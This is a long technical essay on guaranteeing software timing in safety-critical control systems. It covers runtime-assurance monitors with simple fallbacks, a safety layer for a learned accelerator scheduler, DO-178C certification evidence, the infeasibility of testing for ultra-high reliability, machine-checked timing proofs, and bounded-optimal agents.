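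Even if a system is stable in the long run, a disturbance can grow before it shrinks. In the simplified X-29, five misses let the disturbance grow by 84 per cent before the next command. This matters because a nonlinear machine may be able to recover only from small disturbances. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) shows that the set of starting states from which such a machine can recover is typically smaller when runs are missed than when every run is on time.

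To use a weakly hard constraint, engineers also need a timing argument showing that the computer can't miss more deadlines in a row than the control analysis allows.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001, Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complex, untrusted controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks where the controller's commands would lead, and a simple, trusted fallback takes over before the machine reaches a state from which the fallback could not recover it. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". The fallback can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre in an aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

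The monitor has to act while the machine is still safe, because vehicles take time to slow down or turn. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there on. Monitors commonly switch to the fallback before the machine reaches the edge of the set of recoverable states, with a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

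Suppose a vehicle travels towards an obstacle at 10 m/s, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The system needs 0.2 s to detect the danger, switch controllers and start braking. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and deceleration $a$, the distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.2 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 12\ \text{m}.$$

The handover must therefore begin at least 12 m before the obstacle. If the handover takes 0.3 s instead of 0.2 s, the vehicle has only 9 m left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. The guarantee requires the handover to finish within 0.2 s, but it doesn't limit how long the complex controller runs.

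The monitor and the fallback therefore need sound timing bounds and a schedulability analysis, while the complex controller needs only a budget. This division works well because the monitor and the fallback can be small programs in the restricted style that timing tools handle well. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the machine is safe only if both execute correctly in every control cycle. In the original design, a crash of the shared operating system can stop them along with the controller they are meant to back up. *S3A* describes a version that puts them on a separate chip. Its monitor also treats unusual task timing as a possible sign of malware.

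The system also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. Frequent switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone, for the same reason that mixing hits and misses can. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time, so that the vehicle can settle before the complex controller takes over again.

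Some newer designs check safety while the system runs, so they don't need a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that their design prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft under neural-network controllers, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that proving safety on demand gives the complex controller more freedom, but that the time this takes may make small embedded computers miss their deadlines.

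### A safety layer around a learned scheduler

A similar arrangement can protect a schedule. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to decide when each piece of work should run and on which of six specialised chips, called accelerators. Some jobs recur at fixed periods and have hard deadlines, while others are client requests that arrive unpredictably and have soft deadlines. Each job runs a neural network that recognises images or detects objects, and each piece of work is one layer of that network.

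Before the system starts, engineers build a reference timetable for the hard jobs alone, assuming that every piece takes its worst-case time. While it runs, the learned scheduler proposes a plan every 5 ms that mixes hard and soft work. A safety layer checks the plan up to a *cut*, a point in time on each accelerator at which no piece of hard work is half finished. It accepts the plan only if all of these conditions hold:

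- Each piece of hard work runs on an accelerator that can handle it, without overlapping another, and after the pieces whose results it needs.
- If the plan completes a final piece of a hard job, it does so by that job's deadline.
- The plan completes every hard piece that the reference timetable would have completed by the cut.
- If a completed piece supplies data to one still to come, it finishes before the reference timetable starts the later piece.

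If the plan fails any of them, the system discards the soft work in it and follows the reference timetable.

Suppose the timetable runs the first piece of a hard job from 0 to 2 ms on one accelerator and the second from 4 to 7 ms on another. The learned scheduler could use the first 2 ms for a client's request and run the first piece from 2 to 4 ms. With a cutoff at 4 ms, the layer accepts this plan because the first piece's result is ready when the second piece needs it. If the first piece would finish at 5 ms, the layer rejects the plan.

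Blanco and colleagues prove that accepted plans never cause a hard job to miss its deadline. After the cut, the system could always return to the timetable and skip whatever it has already done. Each remaining piece would still have its original slot, with the accelerator free and the inputs ready. The same argument applies at each later cut, so it covers the whole run. The proof does not depend on how the scheduler chose the plan, so it would also hold for a badly trained network.

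Checking only the total remaining work would not be enough. Two processors can do 20 ms of work in a 10 ms window, and three pieces of 6 ms each need only 18 ms. But two of the pieces would have to share a processor, and together they need 12 ms, which is longer than the window.

The layer also lets the learned scheduler be useful. In simulation, with client requests arriving every 10 ms on average, the scheduler met 81.4 per cent of the soft deadlines, while the best competitor under the same hard guarantee met 59.5 per cent. When requests came every 40 ms, the figures were 98.3 and 96.8 per cent. Under the heavier load, the worst-served client had 62 per cent of its requests on time, which was about twice the best competitor's figure but below the lowest target for any client, 70 per cent.

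Training taught the learned scheduler to avoid most misses, but with the safety layer switched off it still missed 0.2 per cent of hard deadlines. With the layer on, it missed none in any experiment. Blanco and colleagues rightly treat the second result only as a check that they had built the layer correctly, since the guarantee comes from the proof.

The proof assumes a known worst-case time for every piece on every accelerator and an upper limit on planning and checking time. The experiments used profiled running times for the pieces. The scheduler's own running time is also partly measured. It takes 592 cycles for each piece of work it considers, which comes to 37.9 microseconds at 1 GHz for the maximum of 64 pieces, or 0.76 per cent of the 5 ms between plans. Limiting the number of pieces keeps this time from growing with the queue, but it doesn't make 592 cycles a sound bound.

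The system can cancel a client's request at any moment, but it never interrupts a piece of hard real-time work. If one of those pieces took longer than its assumed worst-case time, the system could miss a hard deadline even though the plan had passed every check.

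## What evidence of timing do aviation authorities accept, and how much of it can be proved?

Blanco and colleagues could use running times they had only profiled, because a late result in their simulation couldn't hurt anyone. An aircraft maker must defend such figures to a certification authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both accept DO-178C, a standard that industry committees published in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough to fly. The company asking for approval is called the *applicant*.

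### From the severity of a failure to a list of objectives

Safety engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst plausible outcome determines the software's *level*, and the level determines how many objectives the applicant must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
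| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor, such as a change to the flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

One objective is that the code agrees with its detailed requirements, and another is that the tests have run every statement. Someone other than the developer has to carry out any independent check. A control program for an aircraft as unstable as the X-29 would be at level A.

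A program's level, from A to E, takes the place of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the usual limit for civil transport aircraft is $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour, excluding software faults. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would have about a one-in-ten chance of one such failure in 30 years. An engineer can use a hydraulic pump's measured failure rate in that calculation, but has only the level for a program.

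Tests can meet the coverage objectives without including the slowest run. At level A, they must run every statement, take every branch both ways, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the sensor routine, a single condition decides whether a reading needs temperature correction, so one test in which one sensor needs correction and nine don't meets all three requirements. That test takes 330 cycles, while the slowest run takes 600.

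### What section 6.3.4 requires

DO-178C deals with running time in section 6.3.4, which covers reviews and analyses of source code. Item f, on accuracy and consistency, lists "worst-case execution timing" along with matters such as stack usage and conflicts between interrupts. The objective applies at levels A, B and C. The previous version, DO-178B, contains the same item, according to *Efficient Verification of Non-Functional Safety Properties by Abstract Interpretation*.

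According to Rapita Systems, applicants have had to take account of how compiler options, linker options and hardware features affect the worst-case time since 2011. The introduction to section 6.3 now makes clear that they may assess some items by testing. The summary they submit at the end must now also include "timing margins including worst-case execution time".

DO-178C prescribes no method for estimating worst-case execution time, no minimum margin and no acceptable probability of exceeding the estimate. The applicant proposes a method in a plan, which the authority reviews. One company can therefore submit bounds from static analysis, as Airbus could with aiT, and another can submit measured times with a margin.

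Reviewers have to check how a worst-case execution time was obtained. For the sensor routine, a summary could use that term for both the sound bound of 600 cycles and the 576 cycles from testing with a margin.

### When a tool or a proof replaces a person's check

If a tool does a job that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output, the applicant must *qualify* the tool. A companion document, DO-330, explains how, and its requirements depend on which of five levels applies, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. A program that generates level A flight code needs TQL-1, because a mistake in it could introduce an error into the aircraft. The worst a timing analyser can do is fail to detect an error, so it usually needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to skip other checks on software at level A or B.

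At TQL-5, DO-330 requires the applicant to state what the tool must do in the project and show that it does so, but requires no evidence about how the vendor developed the tool. Rapita Systems sells a qualification kit for its timing tool, RapiTime, and notes that applicants need to qualify the tool before using its calculated worst-case figure for item 6.3.4f.

Qualification gives some confidence that the tool works as described, but it doesn't make the figures sound. A qualified analyser will still return too low a figure if an annotation is out of date.

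Another companion document, DO-333, lets applicants use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the applicant must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it is false. DO-333 covers abstract interpretation, the method aiT relies on. For a timing bound, the machine model is the hardest assumption to justify. DO-333 still requires some testing on the real computer, because a proof about the code can't show that the code and the hardware work together.

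### Several cores

DO-178C does not deal with interference between cores. A group of certification authorities published a position paper on it, CAST-32A, in 2016. Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reported plans for joint guidance that year, but EASA did not adopt AMC 20-193 until 2022, and the FAA issued AC 20-193 in January 2024. Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview* describes the two as substantially identical and based on CAST-32A. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) was still listed as active in May 2026.

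Neither document is binding. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) allows an applicant to use another method if it meets the same requirements, provides an equivalent level of safety, and has EASA's approval.

Applicants who follow the guidance must find the *interference channels*, the shared hardware through which a program on one core can delay a program on another. They must then show that they have limited these delays and that every program has enough time when all the others are running in the final configuration. If they can show *robust partitioning*, they may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Robust partitioning requires, among other things, that no program exceeds its allotted time, whatever the other cores are doing.

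Robust partitioning is hard to show. Valsan and colleagues measured slowdowns even with the shared cache divided, so dividing it is not enough. Without robust partitioning, the applicant has to test the programs together, and a change to one can put the timing evidence for the others in doubt.

### The same question in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which assigns each hazard a level from A to D (the most demanding) based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* (2025) lists it with DO-178C among the standards that require applicants to show that tasks meet their deadlines. Showing this requires analysing each program's running time and the schedule. ISO 26262 calls for an upper estimate of execution time and, where programs of different levels share a computer,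 evidence that a less critical program can't delay a more critical one. It too leaves the choice of method to developers. Its numerical failure rates cover only random hardware faults, so it sets no target rate for how often a program may run late either.

### Half a million years of testing

Why not measure the software's failure rate and compare it with $10^{-9}$? Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of running for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below $10^{-9}$, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have had only a 1 per cent chance of completing it:

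$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.01, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} = \frac{4.605}{10^{-9}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}.$$

The required 4.6 billion hours is about 525,000 years. A thousand computers tested in parallel would still need 525 years, and a single failure would raise the total to 6.6 billion hours. The method is practical for modest targets, such as a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour, which a hundred computers could test in less than three weeks.

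Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same figure as a general rule: $4.6 \times 10^{x}$ hours without failure for a rate below $10^{-x}$ per hour. He adds conditions that are hard to meet. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, and somebody must detect every failure. He describes developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without a jammer nearby would not have revealed the dependence.

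In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli start with a stricter requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a 10-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is then $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. They consider several ways to shorten this wait.

Testers could run the software faster than real time, but a flight-control program handles roughly ten or more inputs a second, and testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. They say the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment is correct. This doubt is especially serious for timing, because an emulator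 reproduces a chip's delays only as accurately as its model of the machine allows.

They could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

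Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail on the same run within an hour is about $10^{-8}$. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder for everyone to handle.

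Testing can't establish independence at this level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million. Butler and Finelli point out that a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a failure rate of $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, when the true rate is about $10^{-7}$.

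The $10^{-12}$ probability used in probabilistic timing analysis can be too high when it applies to each run of a frequent task. The X-29's control loop ran up to 144,000 times an hour. If each run had a $10^{-12}$ chance of being late, and one late run counted as a catastrophic failure, the failure rate would be about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, over a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures.

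### Whether a careful process can fill the gap

DO-178C contains no claim that following it establishes the rate where tests can't. Littlewood and Strigini quote an earlier version of the standard, whose committee looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors and found none it could trust. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar passage on methods of predicting reliability, which "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

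Littlewood and Strigini's complaint is that the authorities require a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accept something weaker. In 2011, they acknowledged that some readers had called this a caricature. But they have an argument for why a good process is weak evidence. Suppose that a development method either does or doesn't produce software that meets the target, that each project has the same chance of success, and that nothing is known about this chance beforehand. After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, the probability that the next will succeed is

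$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12 that the next program meets the target, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that it doesn't. Even this estimate is optimistic, because projects are never quite alike and there is little record of which past programs met such a target.

Ultra-reliable products exist. The Bell telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year before a large outage in 1990. But nobody could have known in advance from how they were built that they would be so reliable.

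Engineers disagree about using failure probabilities for software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners they respected rejected such probabilities for design faults and wanted better practices instead. Others argued that DO-178B was right not to require $10^{-9}$ because it cannot be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini answered that probability is still needed to judge which practices work. They added that reviews and proofs, which are meant to remove every fault, are evidence that a program may have no faults but provide little evidence of how often a program with faults will fail.

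This suits timing well because no run exceeds a sound bound, which leaves engineers no overruns to count. Their only doubt is whether the proof is correct and its assumptions hold.

For systems where nobody can remove this doubt, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designs that don't need ultra-reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. A small monitor behind a complex controller, as in the Simplex architecture, fits both recommendations.

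### What proof assistants have checked

Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs. People make mistakes in them, and a proof is about a formal description of the system, which may not match the system itself. *Proof assistants* reduce the risk of mistakes. A person writes the proof in a formal language, sometimes with automated help, and a program checks every step. Researchers have applied them to several parts of the timing argument, but in every part the model of the machine may still not match the real machine.

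In *A Formally Verified WCET Estimation Tool*, Maroneze, Blazy and colleagues (2014) added a timing analyser to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues report that Airbus engineers had already tried CompCert on level A flight-control software. The analyser uses the usual method of finding loop limits and then solving an integer program, and a proof in the assistant Coq (now Rocq) shows that its bound is never too low.

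To find an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop, the analysis removes the statements that don't affect when the loop ends and finds a range for each remaining variable. A program that is certain to stop can't return to exactly the same state, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of possible combinations of values. In one example, one variable has six possible values and another has three, which gives a limit of 18, while the loop actually runs 15 times.

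They did not prove that the integer-program solver was correct. Instead, a small verified checker examines each answer, using a list of multipliers that shows why no larger answer is possible. The sensor routine shows how this works. Let $h$ be the number of times the header runs, $s$ the number of short branches and $l$ the number of long ones. The total time is

$$45 + 5h + 20s + 50l.$$

Since $s + l = h - 1$, this equals $55h - 5 - 30s$. The header runs at most 11 times and $s$ can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 600. A checker can confirm this with a few multiplications and additions, even if the solver that found the answer has bugs.

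Maroneze and colleagues tested the tool on 15 standard benchmark programs, leaving out five because it couldn't bound their loops. For ten of the 15, the best settings gave bounds within about 12 per cent of the exact worst case, and mostly within 4 per cent. For the other five tested, the bounds were roughly double the exact worst case or more. The proof and related definitions took over 15,000 lines of Coq.

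The tool counts every instruction as one unit, so a load that waits 200 cycles for memory counts the same as an addition. It proves a limit on the number of instructions a program executes. To turn this into a time limit, engineers also need a sound limit on how long each instruction can take on the hardware, which the proof does not provide.

An operating system can delay a task even if the task's own timing bound is correct. The seL4 kernel runs with interrupts switched off, so an urgent task may have to wait while the kernel finishes a request from a less important task. In the response-time equation, engineers can treat this wait like time spent waiting for a lock.

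seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-Assurance Timing Analysis for a High-Assurance Real-Time OS*, used this work to analyse the compiled program. Their tools translate both the C code and the machine code into a common language and prove that the two behave alike. Facts already proved about the C code, for instance about what a pointer can refer to, then help to limit loops in the machine code. If the tools need another fact, a programmer can add it as a comment in the source, but must then prove it.

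This improves on the annotations that Airbus and others had to write, because an annotation that fails its proof can't lower the bound unnoticed. Sewell and colleagues found every loop limit they needed without manually inspecting the machine code. They also proved that the control-flow graph is correct, except for a final simplification.

From that point, the analysis relies on a conventional tool, Chronos, for the caches and pipeline, and on a commercial solver. The processor is an ARM1136 running at 532 MHz in Freescale's i.MX 31 chip. The researchers chose it because software can lock contents in its cache, which later ARM processors don't allow. Each of its first-level caches can hold a memory block in any of four places and replaces blocks more or less at random. The researchers could be sure only that the most recently used block was still there, so they modeled each 16-kilobyte cache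 as a simpler one of 4 kilobytes. They also switched off the second-level cache, which lowered their bounds, because that cache made main memory slower to reach and they could rarely prove that it would help.

The strongest part of the timing result is therefore the limit on how many times each piece of code can run. The limit on how long each piece takes is weaker because it depends on an unverified model of a single-core chip. Moving to another processor would require a new hardware model and new checks of the compiled code.

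**Proofs about schedules.** Published schedulability analyses also contain errors. Carmakers had used a response-time analysis for CAN, the network that connects a car's computers, for more than a decade when Davis, Burns and two colleagues showed in 2007 that it could approve messages that would miss their deadlines. To prevent such mistakes, Cerqueira, Stutz and Brandenburg in 2016 introduced Prosa, a library of definitions and scheduling proofs written in the Coq proof assistant. They designed it so that real-time engineers can understand what each theorem assumes.

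A Prosa theorem might state that a task's response time stays below a calculated limit if no run of the task exceeds its execution-time bound and its releases are at least a given time apart. The theorem concerns schedules, so it applies to any hardware that satisfies its assumptions. It assumes that the timing bounds are correct and that the scheduler in use behaves like the one in the proof.

Later work addresses the assumption about the scheduler. In 2019, Guo, Lesourd and colleagues connected Prosa to RT-CertiKOS, a verified kernel, by showing that the kernel's schedules satisfy the conditions of a Prosa theorem. The kernel measures time in timer ticks, which makes the connection easier. *RefinedProsa* (2025) does the same for a C scheduler that, like many small embedded systems, runs without interrupts and so has no regular tick. Its proof covers the C code and allows for the time the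 scheduler uses. But somebody still has to supply time limits for the tasks and for each basic step of the scheduler. The estimator for CompCert can't provide them, because it counts instructions.

A *type* tells a compiler what kind of data a variable holds, such as a number or a list. Some type systems also set a time limit by attaching credits to the data, and the program uses up these credits as it runs. Hofmann and Jost published an early version for memory use in 2003. Hoffmann and others extended it to more kinds of program and other resources in Resource Aware ML.

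In the sensor routine, each pass costs at most 5 cycles for the header and 50 for the long branch. The compiler could give each reading 55 credits and the routine another 50 for the entry, the last check of the header and the exit. A program that never runs out of credits takes at most

$$55n + 50$$

cycles for $n$ readings, or 600 for ten. The compiler doesn't need to be told the number 55. It writes an inequality for each step, requiring the credits to cover the cost, and solves them all together. An engineer who adds two sensors can read off the new limit, 710 cycles, without another analysis. The method fails on some programs that do have a limit, because it can express only certain kinds of formula.

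The proof behind such a system shows that the credits are enough for every run, given a time for each operation. In 2015, Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and Shao adapted the method to C and checked its soundness in Coq. The times for the operations have to be found separately. Jost, Loidl and colleagues obtained theirs in 2009 by running aiT on the basic operations of Hume, a language for embedded systems, on a small Renesas microcontroller. They got good time limits for one of their control programs, but looser ones for others because of the software library for floating-point arithmetic. On a chip with a cache, the fixed time for each operation would have to be its slowest, and where there are timing anomalies, even that might be too low.

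## How does a timing guarantee enter the theory of the best program for a given machine?

Prosa's theorems start from a list of running times and show which deadlines hold. Russell and Subramanian's theory of agents also starts from such a list, but its theorems concern how well an agent can perform on a given machine.

### The definition of bounded optimality

At each time step, an agent receives a *percept*, which is what its sensors report, and carries out an action, which may be to do nothing while it is still computing. An *agent function* assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. It describes the agent's behaviour but not how a computer could produce it. An *agent program* is the code that runs. Running a program $l$ on a machine $M$ produces one agent function, written $Agent(l, M)$. The same program on a slower machine usually produces a different function, because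 its actions come later.

If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, the agent functions that the machine can produce are

$$Feasible(M) = \{f \mid f = Agent(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}.$$

The designer chooses a utility function, which scores the course of events that results from the agent's actions. The value $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected score of program $l$ on machine $M$ over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal program is one with the highest value among all those the machine can run:

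$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

A perfectly rational agent would have the best of *all* agent functions, but in nontrivial environments, usually no program can compute the best action before the next percept arrives. A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at chess under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

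Earlier, in 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed finding the best sequence of computations for each decision, taking into account the resources that thinking uses. This is *metareasoning*, or reasoning about reasoning. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best computation also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that researchers had so far avoided the general problem by simplifying it. Bounded optimality avoids the difficulty because a program's value depends on its whole run, including any time it spends deciding what to think about.

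The definition treats a missed hard deadline only as a loss of score, and the designer chooses the size of the loss. Suppose one program earns 0.5 per decision and is never late. Another earns 0.7 but is late once in a million decisions, and the designer has set the penalty for lateness at 1,000. The second program's expected score is about 0.699, so the definition ranks it higher. The penalty would have to exceed about 200,000 for the first program to rank higher. Engineers who need every deadline met must therefore set a penalty that high or, before looking for the best program, exclude any that can be late.

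### Three kinds of time pressure

To prove anything about particular programs, Russell and Subramanian restrict the problem. The agent works in separate episodes. Each episode ends when the agent acts, and its choice doesn't affect the next episode. Its program is a fixed sequence of *decision procedures*. Each procedure takes a known time $t_i$ and recommends an action with a known quality $q_i$, which is the expected reward for taking that action at the start of the episode. When the agent has to act, it follows the recommendation with the highest $q_i$ from the procedures that have finished.

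Their example has three procedures, which can be called quick, medium and slow.

| Procedure | Quality | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the agent must act by a fixed, known time $t_d$, Theorem 1 shows that the best program is a single procedure, the highest-quality one with $t_i \le t_d$. With a deadline of 6 seconds, this is the medium procedure. Running the quick one first would only make the medium one miss the deadline.

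**Fixed time cost.** Sometimes there is no deadline, but each second of delay lowers the result's value by the same amount $c$, as when a taxi is waiting. Theorem 2 shows that the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest $q_i - ct_i$. With $c = 0.04$, the slow procedure is worth 0.42, the medium one 0.30 and the quick one 0.12.

**Stochastic deadline.** The agent may know only how likely the deadline is to arrive by each moment. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces its arrival and that the agent can respond immediately. A sequence of procedures can now be better than any single one, because the early procedures provide an answer if the deadline comes soon. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th of $m$ procedures finishes, $P_d(t)$ the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$, and $Q_i$ the best quality among the first $i$ procedures.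 The value of the sequence is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\right] Q_i,$$

where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1 because the last answer remains available.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent runs quick, medium and slow in that order. The quick procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the medium one at 7. The slow one would finish at 14, which is always too late. The agent has no answer if the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and one worth 0.5 for the last 3:

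$$V = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

No other sequence does better, although the medium procedure alone is also worth 0.25.

With many procedures, trying every sequence takes too long. Russell and Subramanian first prove that some best sequence has its procedures in order of increasing quality. They then fill in a table whose entry $S(i,t)$ is the highest value of any sequence that ends with procedure $i$ at time $t$:

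$$S(i,t) = \max_{k<i}\left[S(k, t-t_i) + (q_i - q_k)(1 - P_d(t))\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the value of a shorter sequence that ends with procedure $k$. The second is the improvement from $q_k$ to $q_i$ that procedure $i$ adds, which counts only if the deadline comes after $t$. In the example, the quick procedure alone has value 0.16, and adding the medium one gives $0.16 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.25$.

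Theorem 3 shows that this method finds a best sequence in a number of steps proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is the sum of their running times. For 40 procedures that take 1 to 40 seconds, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million, while there are about a trillion possible selections.

### When a running time is wrong

All three theorems take the running times as given. Suppose the deadline is 6 seconds and the agent runs the medium procedure, expecting a reward of 0.5. If the procedure takes 7 seconds, the agent has no answer when it must act, whereas the quick procedure would have earned 0.2. WCET analysis can supply the running times, provided somebody can model the machine.

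The same mistake does less harm when the deadline is uncertain. If the medium procedure takes 7 seconds instead of 5, the value of running the quick procedure and then the medium one falls from 0.25 to 0.19, while the value of running the medium procedure alone falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The sequence loses less because it produces an answer early.

An early answer can also protect against a wrong running-time figure when the deadline is fixed. With 10 seconds available, the agent could run the quick procedure and then the slow one, which should finish at 9 seconds. If the slow one takes 11 seconds, the agent still has the quick answer, worth 0.2. But if the slow one takes 9 seconds, the 2 seconds spent on the quick procedure make it miss a deadline it would have met alone.

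A real procedure's running time varies between runs, so an engineer might set each $t_i$ to a sound timing bound. Every procedure then finishes no later than the calculation assumes, and the agent's value is at least the calculated one. But the chosen program may not be the best if the bounds are loose. For example, if the medium procedure never takes more than 5 seconds but its bound is 6.5, the calculation excludes it under the 6-second deadline, and the agent earns 0.2 instead of 0.5. A claim that the program is bounded optimal therefore depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on their soundness.

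The time taken to respond to the deadline signal needs a bound too. In the theory, noticing the signal, selecting the best answer and acting on it take zero time, but on a real computer each step uses some of the time available.

### Sorting letters with 40 networks

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine must deal with each letter before the next one arrives, which happens at a random time. It can always send a letter to a reject bin immediately.

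They assumed 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, where a network that runs for $t$ seconds reads the code correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. That probability is about 59 per cent after 1 second, 84 per cent after 2 and 99 per cent after 5. They compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, one choosing the network that would finish before 50 per cent of arrivals and the other choosing the network that would finish before 90 per cent.

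The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7 per cent higher without extra hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them, because it had a rough answer ready if the next letter came early. In another test, the gaps between letters became more irregular while their average stayed at 20 seconds. This hardly affected the sequence, and its lead over the single network grew.

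The sequence can't do worse than the best single network here, because the candidate sequences include those with only one network. The simulation shows how large the gain can be for one assumed accuracy curve when running times are always exact.

### Learning the procedures but not their times

The theorems also assume that the procedures and their qualities are known. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent whose designers learn both from examples. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm produces one procedure and an estimate of its quality. The agent then arranges the procedures with the methods above.

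Two errors can make the result worse than the bounded-optimal program. A learned procedure may fall short of the best one with the same running time, by at most $\epsilon$, and each estimate of quality may be wrong by at most $\epsilon_q$. Theorem 7 limits the total loss. Except in unlucky cases, whose combined probability is below $m(\delta + \delta_q)$, the program $l$ built this way satisfies

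$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - (\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q).$$

Here $m$ is the number of procedures in the bounded-optimal program, $\delta$ is the probability that one learned procedure exceeds its error limit, and $\delta_q$ is the probability that one estimate exceeds its limit. The estimation error counts twice because the agent may overrate the sequence it chooses and underrate a better one. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, $m$ is 5 and both probabilities are 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 with a probability above 99 per cent.

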